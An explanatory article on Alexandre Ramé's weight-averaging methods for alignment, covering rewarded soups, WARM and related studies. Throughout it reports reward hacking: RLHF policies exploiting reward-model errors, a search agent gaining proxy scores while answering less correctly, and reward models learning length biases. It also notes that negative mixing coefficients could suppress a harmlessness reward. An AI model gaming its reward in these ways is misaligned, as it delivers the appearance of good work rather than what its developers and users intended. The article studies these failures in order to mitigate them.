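# Alexandre Ramé on weight averaging for alignment and against reward hacking

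## Ramé's research and how averaging model weights works

Weight averaging, or model merging, combines several neural networks into one by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alexandre Ramé, a machine-learning researcher, argues that it can improve the robustness of alignment training, the stage at which developers try to make a language model behave as people want. He and his colleagues have proposed three methods for this stage: rewarded soups in 2023, then WARM and WARP in 2024. The idea came out of earlier work on image classifiers that fail when the images change.

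Ramé first worked on deep learning at the company Heuritech, then took his doctorate at Sorbonne Université in Paris under Matthieu Cord, with an internship at Meta during that time. He defended his thesis, *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks* (2023), in October 2023 and then joined Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's index page *Ramé, Alexandre* lists papers up to 2025, the newest of them on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. In the thesis, he argues that alignment fails largely because models meet situations their training did not cover, so "tools from the OOD generalization literature could help to tackle the alignment challenge". OOD, or out-of-distribution, data is unlike the training data. By July 2024, in a talk also titled *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks* (2024), he had narrowed the programme to one tool: "Investigate how model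 merging can align towards better and safer models."

### Training on human feedback, and how it goes wrong

A language model is a network that developers first pre-train to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They then turn it into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the network further on example answers, which gives the SFT model.

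In the second, people look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). For a pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the formula uses only the gap, a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

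The third step is the reinforcement learning. A copy of the SFT model, from here on the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy and π₀ the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over answers that the policy itself writes. It is zero while the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the SFT model would hardly ever give. The number β sets the price of moving away.

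The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Even the human judgements behind it are noisy. Ramé's defence slides for *Diverse and Efficient Ensembling of Deep Networks* (2023) report about 65% agreement between labellers. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without doing what the designers intended. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, some will hang up on callers with difficult problems, so the number of closed calls rises while the service gets worse. A policy trained with RLHF can also learn to hack its reward, since training rewards any answer that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind that people compared, but it penalises every departure from the SFT model, including improvements.

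### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Prediction ensembling is an old way to compensate for an unreliable model. It runs M models on the same input and averages their outputs, so that where the models make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. However, every answer takes M runs, and all M models have to sit in memory. Weight averaging instead averages the M sets of parameters once, producing a single model of the ordinary size that is used from then on.

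It is not obvious why averaging weights should work, because networks are nonlinear and the effect of each parameter depends on the others. A network with two hidden units can show the problem. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let network A compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every x. Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped.

| | Unit 1, weight in | Unit 1, weight out | Unit 2, weight in | Unit 2, weight out | Output |
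|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Network B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks output x, and so does their prediction ensemble, but the network with averaged weights outputs 0 for every input. The error grows between A and the midpoint. At a fraction α of the distance from A to B, the output is (1 − 2α)² · x, which is a quarter of x at α = 0.25 and 0 at the midpoint. Researchers call such a rise in error a loss barrier, which *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines as the largest increase in loss on the straight line between two networks.

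A real hidden layer may have thousands of units, and reordering them in any way leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with their units in the same order. One could reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging, but Ramé reports poor results from this in his defence slides.

Shared pre-training usually avoids the problem. If both networks start as copies of one pre-trained model, each unit already has a role when fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning normally changes the weights too little to alter that role. For example, if training changes the incoming weights of two copies of network A to 1.1 and −0.9 in the first and 0.9 and −1.1 in the second, each copy is wrong by a tenth of x on every input. Averaging the two copies gives incoming weights of 1 and −1, which produce exactly the right output.

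This property is called linear mode connectivity, meaning that one can interpolate between the weights of two models without losing performance. Ramé's fairly strict definition requires that, for every mixing fraction λ between 0 and 1, the mixed model's accuracy be at least about as high as the same mixture of the two models' separate accuracies. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) credits the first observation to Nagarajan and Kolter in 2019, for networks that shared an initialization but saw their data in different orders, and the term to Frankle and colleagues in 2020. Linear mode connectivity is an empirical regularity that can fail, for instance when a high learning rate moves a model out of the region of weight space it shares with the other models.

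Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, turned the regularity into a practical method. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best run; a soup averages their weights instead. The team fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, a pre-trained image model, on the ImageNet classification task. The best single copy reached 80.38% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 47.83% on five test sets of altered or unusual images. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97% and 51.45%, slightly worse on familiar images and clearly better on unfamiliar ones. A "greedy" soup, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, beat the best copy on both measures, with 81.03% and 50.75%. The prediction ensemble did about as well (81.19% and 50.77%) but had to run every one of its models.

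### Diverse weight averaging

Why averaging should help most on unfamiliar images was the question that Ramé took up in the same year. The usual answer was that averaged weights lie in a flatter part of the loss landscape, where small changes matter less. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, or DiWA, found this insufficient, partly because a training method that seeks out flatness directly did worse than averaging under changed conditions. They started from the ensemble instead. When the averaged models lie close together in weights, the averaged network gives nearly the same output as the ensemble of its members, and the theory of ensembles then carries over. For M models and squared error, the expected error on the test data is the average over test inputs of

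bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance,

plus a remainder of order Δ², the locality term.

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction of models trained in this way. Variance measures how much a single run's predictions vary around that average, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from it together. Δ is the largest distance between any member's weights and the averaged weights, and the remainder is the error from treating a weight average as an ensemble. If M is 20 and the covariance is half the variance, the two middle terms add up to 0.525 of the variance, compared with the full variance for a single model. If all runs made identical predictions, covariance would equal variance and averaging would bring no improvement.

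So the models being averaged should disagree in their predictions while staying close in their weights, but these aims conflict. As a compromise, DiWA starts every run from the same pre-trained network, varies settings such as the learning rate, dropout and data order within a mild range, and averages the resulting weights. When the team used extreme settings or gave the runs different starting classifiers, the averaged model could perform worse than the individual models.

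The formula also shows that averaging leaves bias unchanged. Ramé and colleagues link variance to changes in the inputs, such as testing on paintings after training on photographs, though their proof assumes very wide networks, which behave more simply than real ones. They link bias to changes in the relation between input and label. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label during training and this correlation reverses at test time. Weight averaging fails there because every run makes the same mistake, so averaging does not cancel it.

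The main test was DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into several domains. Researchers train a model on all but one domain, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. DiWA averaged 68.0% accuracy, against 66.9% for the previous best method and 63.3% for ordinary training. However, the 68.0% result used 60 runs and a better starting classifier. With that classifier and 20 runs, choosing the best run gave 65.6%, ensembling the predictions 67.2%, and averaging the weights 67.6%. Averaging therefore beat selection by about two points and at least matched the ensemble, while needing a twentieth of the compute to run. Ramé concedes in the thesis that the theory does not explain why averaging would outperform an ensemble that it only approximates.

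### Model Ratatouille

If diversity helps averaging, starting every model from the same weights is a disadvantage because it limits how much the models can differ. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) eased this limit by starting from different models, each already fine-tuned on another task. Many such models are available online, and the ones used all come from the same pre-trained network. The method fine-tunes each model on the target task, then averages their weights. Earlier recycling methods either picked one auxiliary task, which hurt results when the choice was bad, or averaged the auxiliary models before training on the target task, which the team believed removed the diversity too soon.

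On DomainBed, with 20 runs, Ratatouille reached 68.1%, only half a point above a plain soup's 67.6%. The result on TerraIncognita is more informative because its camera-trap photographs of wild animals resemble none of the auxiliary tasks. Poorly chosen auxiliary tasks did Ratatouille little harm there. It scored 51.8%, about level with the soup's 51.4%, while both older recycling schemes dropped to 46.7%.

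The important finding for the later alignment work is that linear mode connectivity could hold between models with different fine-tuning histories. However, when one of the auxiliary tasks was the distant medical dataset RxRx, connectivity failed for two targets, TerraIncognita and another medical dataset. The team suggests that for connectivity to hold, either the auxiliary or the target task must resemble the pre-training.

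### From changed images to flawed rewards

In both papers, the labels were correct but the images changed. In RLHF, the training target may itself be wrong, and Ramé connects the two problems in the closing chapter of the thesis. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers written by an early version of the language model, but it then has to score answers from a policy that reinforcement learning keeps changing. These answers drift away from the reward model's training data, much like a shift from photographs to paintings, and its errors grow on the kinds of answers that training pushes the policy towards. The policy faces a similar shift when its prompts come from real users instead of the training set.

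The analogy holds for errors that differ from run to run. Averaging would not remove an error that all the human judges share, such as a preference for confident answers, because every reward model trained on their judgements would inherit it. Such an error falls under bias in the DiWA formula.

Two smaller experiments supported the argument. In one, from the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues averaged classifiers trained with three different objectives and got 69.1% on a held-out domain of art images, against 67.7% when all the runs used the ordinary objective. Models trained with different objectives could evidently still be averaged, and rewarded soups later relied on this. In the other, which the thesis calls preliminary, Ramé trained two models on the same data but corrupted some of the labels for one of them. The prediction ensemble could still reproduce the false labels, but the weight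 average did not. His explanation, in the 2024 talk, is that averaging weights removes features specific to a single run, such as memorised errors. In his defence slides, he had already proposed the next step, which was to train several reward models on human preferences, average their weights, and train the policy with the result.

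## Rewarded soups: one model per reward, mixed after training

By the time of his defence, Ramé had already used weight averaging for alignment, by averaging policies trained on different rewards. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people want different things from a language model. Some care most that it is harmless, others want direct answers or an entertaining companion, and people disagree about politics and aesthetics. But RLHF maximises a single number, so developers with several rewards usually add them up with fixed weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. This settles the trade-off before training begins.

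A user who would have preferred 0.4 and 0.6 then gets the wrong policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, when the KL penalty is small, a policy trained for one weighting does strictly worse under another weighting than a system that applies the user's own weighting afterwards, when selecting an answer. The loss disappears only if the same answers are best under both weightings.

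### The recipe and the baseline

The standard remedy is multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which trains a separate policy for each of many weightings. With N rewards, each run maximises

μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … + μ_N R_N,

where the weights μ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Once the developers know what a user wants, they pick the policy that suits that user best. The trouble is the number of runs. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, two rewards allow 11 weightings and four rewards allow 286.

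Rewarded soups need only N runs. Developers make N copies of one SFT model and train each copy on a different reward, which gives N specialists with weights θ₁ to θ_N. They then choose coefficients λ, which also add up to 1, and compute a single model with the weights

λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

They can set λ equal to the user's preferences μ, or try many values and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. Neither method requires further training. If the user's preferences change, only λ has to change, while adding a new reward takes one extra training run.

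Rewarded soups take their name from model soups, but model soups average the weights from runs that share an objective. When Ramé and colleagues mixed policies trained on the same reward, they reached only a small part of the range of trade-offs.

### Two hypotheses and a lemma

The method depends on two assumptions, which the team calls working hypotheses because it has no general proof of either. The first extends linear mode connectivity from one performance measure to several. For every reward R_k and every choice of λ,

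R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N).

If one specialist scores 10 on helpfulness and the other scores 4, an equal mixture of their weights must score at least 7.

The second hypothesis is that the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one reward without losing on another. Every optimal trade-off would then be available for some λ. Since the true front of a large network is unknown, the team compares the soup with MORL policies trained by the same procedure.

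Lemma 1 shows that some mixture maximises the user's real reward if the second hypothesis holds and that reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, μ̂₁R₁ + … + μ̂_N R_N, for some weights μ̂. A model that maximises this sum must lie on the Pareto front, because any model that beat it on the proxies would also have a higher sum. Under the second hypothesis the mixtures cover the front, so one of them reaches the maximum.

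The first hypothesis can hold while the second fails. As an illustration (not one of the team's experiments), take a model with only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

R₁ = −(x² + 4y²) and R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²).

| Model | (x, y) | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for R₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Specialist for R₂ | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
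| Best model for equal preferences | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Averaging the specialists' scores gives −2.5 on each reward. The equal mixture scores −1.25 on each, so it passes the first test, as does every other mixture of the two. But the model at (0.8, 0.2) beats the equal mixture on both rewards, and no mixture can produce it because all mixtures lie on the line where x equals y. R₂ is four times as sensitive to x as R₁ is, and R₁ is four times as sensitive to y as R₂ is. A good compromise therefore takes x mostly from the second specialist and y mostly from the first, but a soup must use the same coefficient for every parameter.

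Ramé and colleagues bound this loss for two quadratic rewards whose sensitivities one can compare parameter by parameter. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to any one parameter, and let Δ be what each specialist loses on the other's reward, assumed equal for both. For a user who gives weight μ to the second reward, the best mixture falls short of the best possible model by at most

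μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² · Δ / ( μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M ).

In the example, M is 4, Δ is 5 and μ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.45. The actual gap, between −0.8 and −1.25, equals that bound. With M at 1 the gap would be zero, and with M at 10 it could reach 0.84. Quadratic rewards are a reasonable approximation only while the specialists' weights stay close together. The team points out that separate coefficients for each parameter would remove the problem, but estimating the sensitivities is hard in a network with billions of parameters.

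### What the experiments found

For the language experiments, the team used an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7b, an open model from Meta. In the summarisation tests, one reward model scored how complete a summary was and the other how faithful it was to the source. Moving λ from one specialist to the other changed the text gradually. For a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the completeness specialist's summary included the UN, the US embassy and the no-go zones, while the faithfulness specialist's summary was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

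To compare whole fronts, the team measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, the soup scored 0.367 and MORL 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soup was slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. The soup came close to MORL with only two training runs, while MORL needed several. But these scores came from the reward models used in training, and no human judges compared the summaries.

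The captioning test used five automatic metrics, all of which compare a caption's wording with human-written captions. The starting network's developers had already trained it on one, CIDEr. Ramé and colleagues trained a copy on each of the other four and averaged all five sets of weights. The averaged network beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr. For the pair BLEU1 and ROUGE, the soup and MORL had the same area, 0.140. Averaging the specialists' predictions did better than averaging their weights, but took twice as much compute to run.

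In the locomotion test, a simulated humanoid had to run. One reward counted only speed, and the other subtracted a penalty for forceful movements. The soup gave a usable range between risky and cautious running, but a single model trained with MORL at half the penalty did slightly better than any mixture.

In image generation, the results depended on how compatible the rewards were. With two models of aesthetic taste, the soup's front lay above MORL's, and adding 10 or 20% of the second specialist even raised the score on the first specialist's own reward. The team suspects that averaging also reduces noise, as in ordinary model soups. When they added a detector for unsafe images as a third reward, MORL did better than the soup. The detector flagged poor images less often, so its score rose as image quality fell. The team concedes that soups will probably do worse with fully antagonistic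 rewards, because training on them pushes the specialists further apart.

In the captioning test, they also found a partial fix, which was to place a MORL policy between the two specialists and mix towards it. This improved the front, so the original mixtures had not been strictly Pareto-optimal, although the second hypothesis requires them to be.

### Who decides the trade-off

Ramé and his co-authors also make a political argument. When engineers fix the reward weights before training, they decide for everyone else, often without documenting why, and the preferences they train on come from a small group of paid labellers, mostly in the United States. Choosing λ after training makes the decision visible and lets other people make it. In their conference slides, they suggest that an external, non-technical committee could regulate the choice. They also expect the method to serve under-represented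 groups better, and Ramé listed "less ideological hegemony" among its benefits at his defence.

They also warn that a model tuned to each user could reinforce that user's biases and narrow what they read, which might make public debate more polarised. Their answer is "personalization within bounds", a phrase from Kirk and colleagues. People could choose any mixture, but only of specialists whose rewards have been carefully inspected.

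This makes one decision more open, but whoever trains the specialists still chooses the rewards. If no specialist represents a group's views, no setting of λ will give that group what it wants. Anyone who holds the specialists' weights can also set λ outside the range from 0 to 1. The team did this in the captioning test and found that a negative coefficient could push a reward down, and someone could do the same to a harmlessness reward. Even inside the range, a user can favour helpfulness at the expense of safety, a risk that *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) raises about steerable models in general.

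### Whether soups reduce reward misspecification

Ramé and colleagues claim that soups reduce reward misspecification, the mismatch between the proxy reward and what users want. Lemma 1 supports the claim for one kind of mismatch, where the proxies are right but their weighting is wrong. The lemma doesn't cover cases where users also care about something that none of the proxies measures, such as whether a summary is easy to read.

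Errors that all the proxies share, such as the preference for confident answers, remain a problem here too, because every specialist can learn to exploit them and no weighting cancels them. This could happen in the test with a conversational assistant, where the four reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. The paper warns that policies may hack the proxies.

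Some evidence extends beyond the linear case. In captioning, the team scored mixtures of the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists on metrics that neither had trained on, and the mixtures consistently outperformed both specialists. But those metrics also measure overlap with human captions, so they closely resemble the training rewards. The result suggests that mixing tolerates a modest mismatch with the training rewards, but it is little evidence about preferences of a quite different kind.

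Summing rewards, as MORL does, can itself encourage reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards. Its scores for grounding, cost and redundancy improved while it gave fewer correct answers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern with rewards for format and length, and argues that it can occur even when each reward is valid. Rewarded soups avoid the sum during training, but this is not obviously safer. A specialist trained only to reduce cost gets no reward for correctness, and adding it to a soup would bring in whatever behavior it learned.

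### Rivals, and tests on conflicting rewards

Other groups soon proposed similar methods. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained one policy per stated preference, such as for a certain style, and merged the policies when a user asked for a combination. In simulated comparisons, the merged models won 53.04% of the time against a MORL baseline. The larger benefit was that adding preferences required less training. When Jang and colleagues added two styles, "sassy" and "sarcastic", the number of possible combinations rose to 16. They trained only two new policies for the soup but had to retrain the baseline on all 16 combinations.

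Rewards-in-Context (2024) trains one model instead of merging several. It puts the desired rewards in the prompt during supervised fine-tuning so that the model learns to follow them, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

The most direct challenge came from a Google team that included Ramé. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) still mixes weights but changes the training. Each step draws a random weighting of the rewards, mixes the model weights to match, generates an answer with the mixed model, and updates all the components using the reward under that weighting. This trains the mixtures themselves, whereas rewarded soups train only the single-reward models. On summarisation, the new method largely beat rewarded soups on both rewards at once. The soup remained better at the extremes, where it is just one of the single-reward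 models.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a prompt that has three possible answers. The first reward scores them 1, 0 and 0.75, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.75. For a user who weighs the rewards equally, the third answer is best, with 0.75 against 0.5 for the others. It stays best as long as each reward gets between a quarter and three quarters of the weight. But without a KL penalty, one specialist always gives the first answer and the other always gives the second. Neither learns to give the third, and in the team's test the soup did not give it either.

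In theory, a KL penalty can fix the mixture. Suppose the SFT model gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1. Each ideal specialist then gives the third answer a probability of about 8%, and averaging the specialists' log-probabilities raises it to 86%. At a β of 0.02, the specialists would give that answer about four times in a million, so training would hardly ever try it and could not learn its probability accurately. Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for mixed log-probabilities, which weight mixing only approximates. They show that small training errors in the specialists lead to only small errors in the mixture if each specialist gives reasonable probability to the other's answers. Otherwise, the guarantee fails.

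Later work has tried to improve rewarded soups by changing either the specialists or the single mixing coefficient. *Merge and Guide* (2025) trains each specialist on a blend of rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, and finds that merging these models comes much closer to the optimum than merging models trained on a single reward. The partial fix in the 2023 captioning test followed the same logic. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) replaces the single coefficient, which caused the loss in the quadratic example, with coefficients that vary by layer and context. *RecSoup* (2026) learns the coefficients for recommender systems, where using the user's preferences directly as λ gave worse Pareto fronts.

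The amount of training the specialists share also matters. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that interpolating between two teacher policies for a simulated running robot gave poor compromises, even though they started from the same initial weights and had fairly similar preferences. One weighted two goals 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. Ramé and colleagues had pre-trained their humanoid to run before training it on separate rewards, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

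Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on a 7-billion-parameter model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives. They trained models at weightings 0.2 apart and merged neighbours to reach the points between, which is easier than mixing two extremes. Compared with models trained directly for those points, the merged models were off by 1.14 on average across the two scores, while the nearest existing models were off by 1.69. Merging was still far off on helpfulness at a weighting of 0.9, and the study used only one training run per setting.

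They also asked when an adjustable mix is worth having. In one dataset of human ratings, helpfulness and correctness scores favored different answers in only 3% of pairs, and one model could improve both. For helpfulness and brevity, the figure was 77%, and users faced a trade-off.

The strongest evidence against mixing independently trained specialists comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, adds a small set of trainable weights for each reward to a frozen model and trains these sets together under changing mixtures, much as Wang and colleagues did. They compared it with plain interpolation and several more elaborate merging methods on four models with up to 27 billion parameters. LambdaMix covered a larger area of trade-offs than every merging method on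 both main tasks, including helpfulness against harmlessness. But it needs all the rewards when training starts, whereas a rewarded soup can add a new specialist later without changing the existing ones.

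## WARM: averaging reward models to limit reward hacking

WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages reward models, whereas rewarded soups average policies and take the reward models as given. Three months after Ramé's defence, *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) carried out the plan from his slides.

Ramé and his co-authors trace reward hacking to two problems. The first is that the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data, as Ramé had described in the thesis. They add that a reward model also tends to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar answers. An undeserved high score pulls the policy towards even less familiar answers, where the next errors may be larger.

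The second problem is noise in the preference labels. The people who compared answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Tired or confused labellers may fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness, and a reward model that fits their labels closely learns to reward the same cues.

Prediction ensembles were already a common remedy, but they take a lot of compute because every member has to score every answer the policy generates during training.

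### The procedure

Each reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a score. Ramé and colleagues first train this layer alone, then give every copy the same trained layer. Starting from a random layer would distort what the network has already learned and could push the copies' weights too far apart to average.

They then fine-tune M copies on the same preference data, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout as in DiWA, and average the weights:

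φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M.

For more diversity, the copies can start from different checkpoints, versions of the model saved during a single run of supervised fine-tuning. The team used checkpoints from steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000, and called this variant Baklava because the training paths fan out from the pre-trained model and meet again at the average, forming a diamond. It has the same aim as Model Ratatouille but needs no auxiliary tasks. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run takes less compute but worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

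To check that reward models' weights can be mixed, the team tested mixtures of two reward models on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by models that had not produced the training data. The mixtures were at least as accurate as linear mode connectivity requires. The gains were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%, and ensembles did about as well as weight averages.

### Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

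The DiWA theory left open why a weight average sometimes does better than an ensemble, and the WARM paper offers an explanation. It uses a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of an answer, such as its length or whether it mentions the main event, and the second turns these features into a score.

In each training run, the first layer learns a given feature (f = 1) with probability p and otherwise misses it (f = 0). The second layer uses exactly the features the first supplies, so its weight for the feature is also f. The feature's influence on the score is the product f × f, which equals f.

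An ensemble computes this product in every model and then averages the results. As M grows without limit, the average of f approaches p.

Weight averaging reverses these steps. It first averages each layer across the models, which gives p in both layers, and the merged network then multiplies the two, so the feature's influence is p². For a finite M, the same reasoning gives an expected influence of p² + p(1 − p)/M.

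| Probability that a run learns the feature | Influence in an ensemble | Influence after averaging 6 models | Influence as M grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an ensemble, the feature with a probability of 0.9 counts 4.5 times as much as the one with 0.2. Under weight averaging, it counts about 12 times as much with six models, and the ratio approaches about 20 as the number of models grows. If a network memorises a false label by relying on an accidental detail, other runs will probably rely on different details, so averaging weakens each of them.

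A bias that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full influence and can even gain influence relative to other features. Suppose every run learns to favour long summaries but only half learn to reward accuracy. Length then counts twice as much as accuracy in an ensemble and four times as much under weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM will probably do the same, and that removing such a bias may take other methods.

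The derivation makes the strong assumptions that features do not overlap, that an answer consists of its features plus a little noise, and that a run learns each feature completely or not at all. It also assumes that the second layer is optimal for unlimited training data and that runs learn features independently. Real reward models share their pre-training, so what they learn is hardly independent. With L layers and similar assumptions at each, the influence becomes p^L. In a 24-layer network, a feature that 90% of runs learn would then keep only 8% of its influence, so the formula is better read as showing the direction of the effect than as predicting its size in large models.

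### The test with false labels

To test the claim about memorisation, the team swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, trained two reward models on this data, and compared the models' weight average with their ensemble. The weight average reproduced fewer of the false labels. It did slightly worse on training pairs with correct labels, about as well or better on new pairs like those in training, and better on summaries from other models. Other pairs of reward models showed the same pattern. The differences stayed within about six percentage points on the false labels and two on the summaries from other models.

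This fits the theory, but swapped labels are an easy kind of noise for WARM. Ramé and colleagues describe no pattern in which labels they swapped, so each false label is probably an isolated error that a model has to memorise. A labeller who resorts to judging answers by length repeats the same error, which the model in every run can learn as a rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that WARM resists careless mistakes, but it doesn't test WARM against the habits that Ramé and colleagues name as a source of noise.

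### Summaries chosen and trained with WARM

The main experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. The preference labels came from a large language model, PaLM-L, rather than from people. The team trained ten reward models from PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model in the same family, ranked them by accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, and averaged the weights of the best M.

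Ramé and his colleagues measured the results in two ways. One was a control reward, the score from a larger reward model that was pre-trained separately and was not used to train the policy. The other was PaLM-L's choice between two summaries.

The first test was best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. WARM's picks beat random summaries up to 92.5% of the time. On the control reward, averaging two models did better than ensembling them, and averaging six did better still. The second most accurate reward model sometimes chose better summaries than the most accurate one, so it is hard to pick a single model in advance.

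The second test was reinforcement learning, where a policy can move much further from the SFT model. Choosing the best of 1,000 summaries gives a KL of about 5.9, while the trained policies reached values in the hundreds. The control reward rose and then collapsed while the policy was still training to raise its proxy reward. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. Averaging six models also gave a higher peak than averaging two, but ten gave no higher peak than six, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. With an ensemble of two models, the control reward collapsed early and stayed well below that of two averaged models.

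With PaLM-L as the judge, the policy trained for 3,500 steps with six averaged reward models beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons. It beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

### How this compares with other work on overoptimisation

The rise and fall follows a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured at OpenAI. They let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled the training pairs for smaller proxy models, so they could track the true reward exactly while a policy optimised the proxy. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

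d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N, and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Take best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back to zero when d is 4. Halving b moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger proxy models improved the gold reward mainly by lowering b, and more preference data also helped.

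*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) updates this work with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and noisy labels. It reports a good fit for a curve that grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In the WARM experiments, however, averaging reward models raised the control reward at a given distance. The best KL penalty was also weaker with WARM than with a single reward model, so the policy could safely move further.

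The 79.4% figure is less secure than these curves. PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so if it is biased towards some style, the reward models can learn that bias and PaLM-L will then favour the resulting summaries. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found more reward hacking when they evaluated policies with a separate language model that had never seen the proxies' training preferences than with a large reward model trained on those preferences. Ramé and colleagues collected no human ratings of their own, relying instead on earlier findings that AI labels of this kind agree with human judgement about as well as people agree with each other.

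To save compute, the team tested ensembles of only two models, so the results don't show whether averaging six models works better than an ensemble of six. All the evidence comes from small models on a single task.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much the source of diversity matters. They pre-trained T5, an open Google model, from five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times to get 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores differed much more on answers from a trained policy, especially between reward models from different pre-training runs.

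When the largest of these reward models picked the best of several TL;DR summaries, a single model achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the SFT model. An ensemble of five that shared their pre-training reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five different pre-training runs reached 90%. WARM can't use this more valuable kind of diversity because weight averaging only works when the models share their pre-training, which Ramé and colleagues list among its disadvantages. They add that an ensemble can lower the reward when its members disagree, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that simply averaging the members' rewards usually did about as well.

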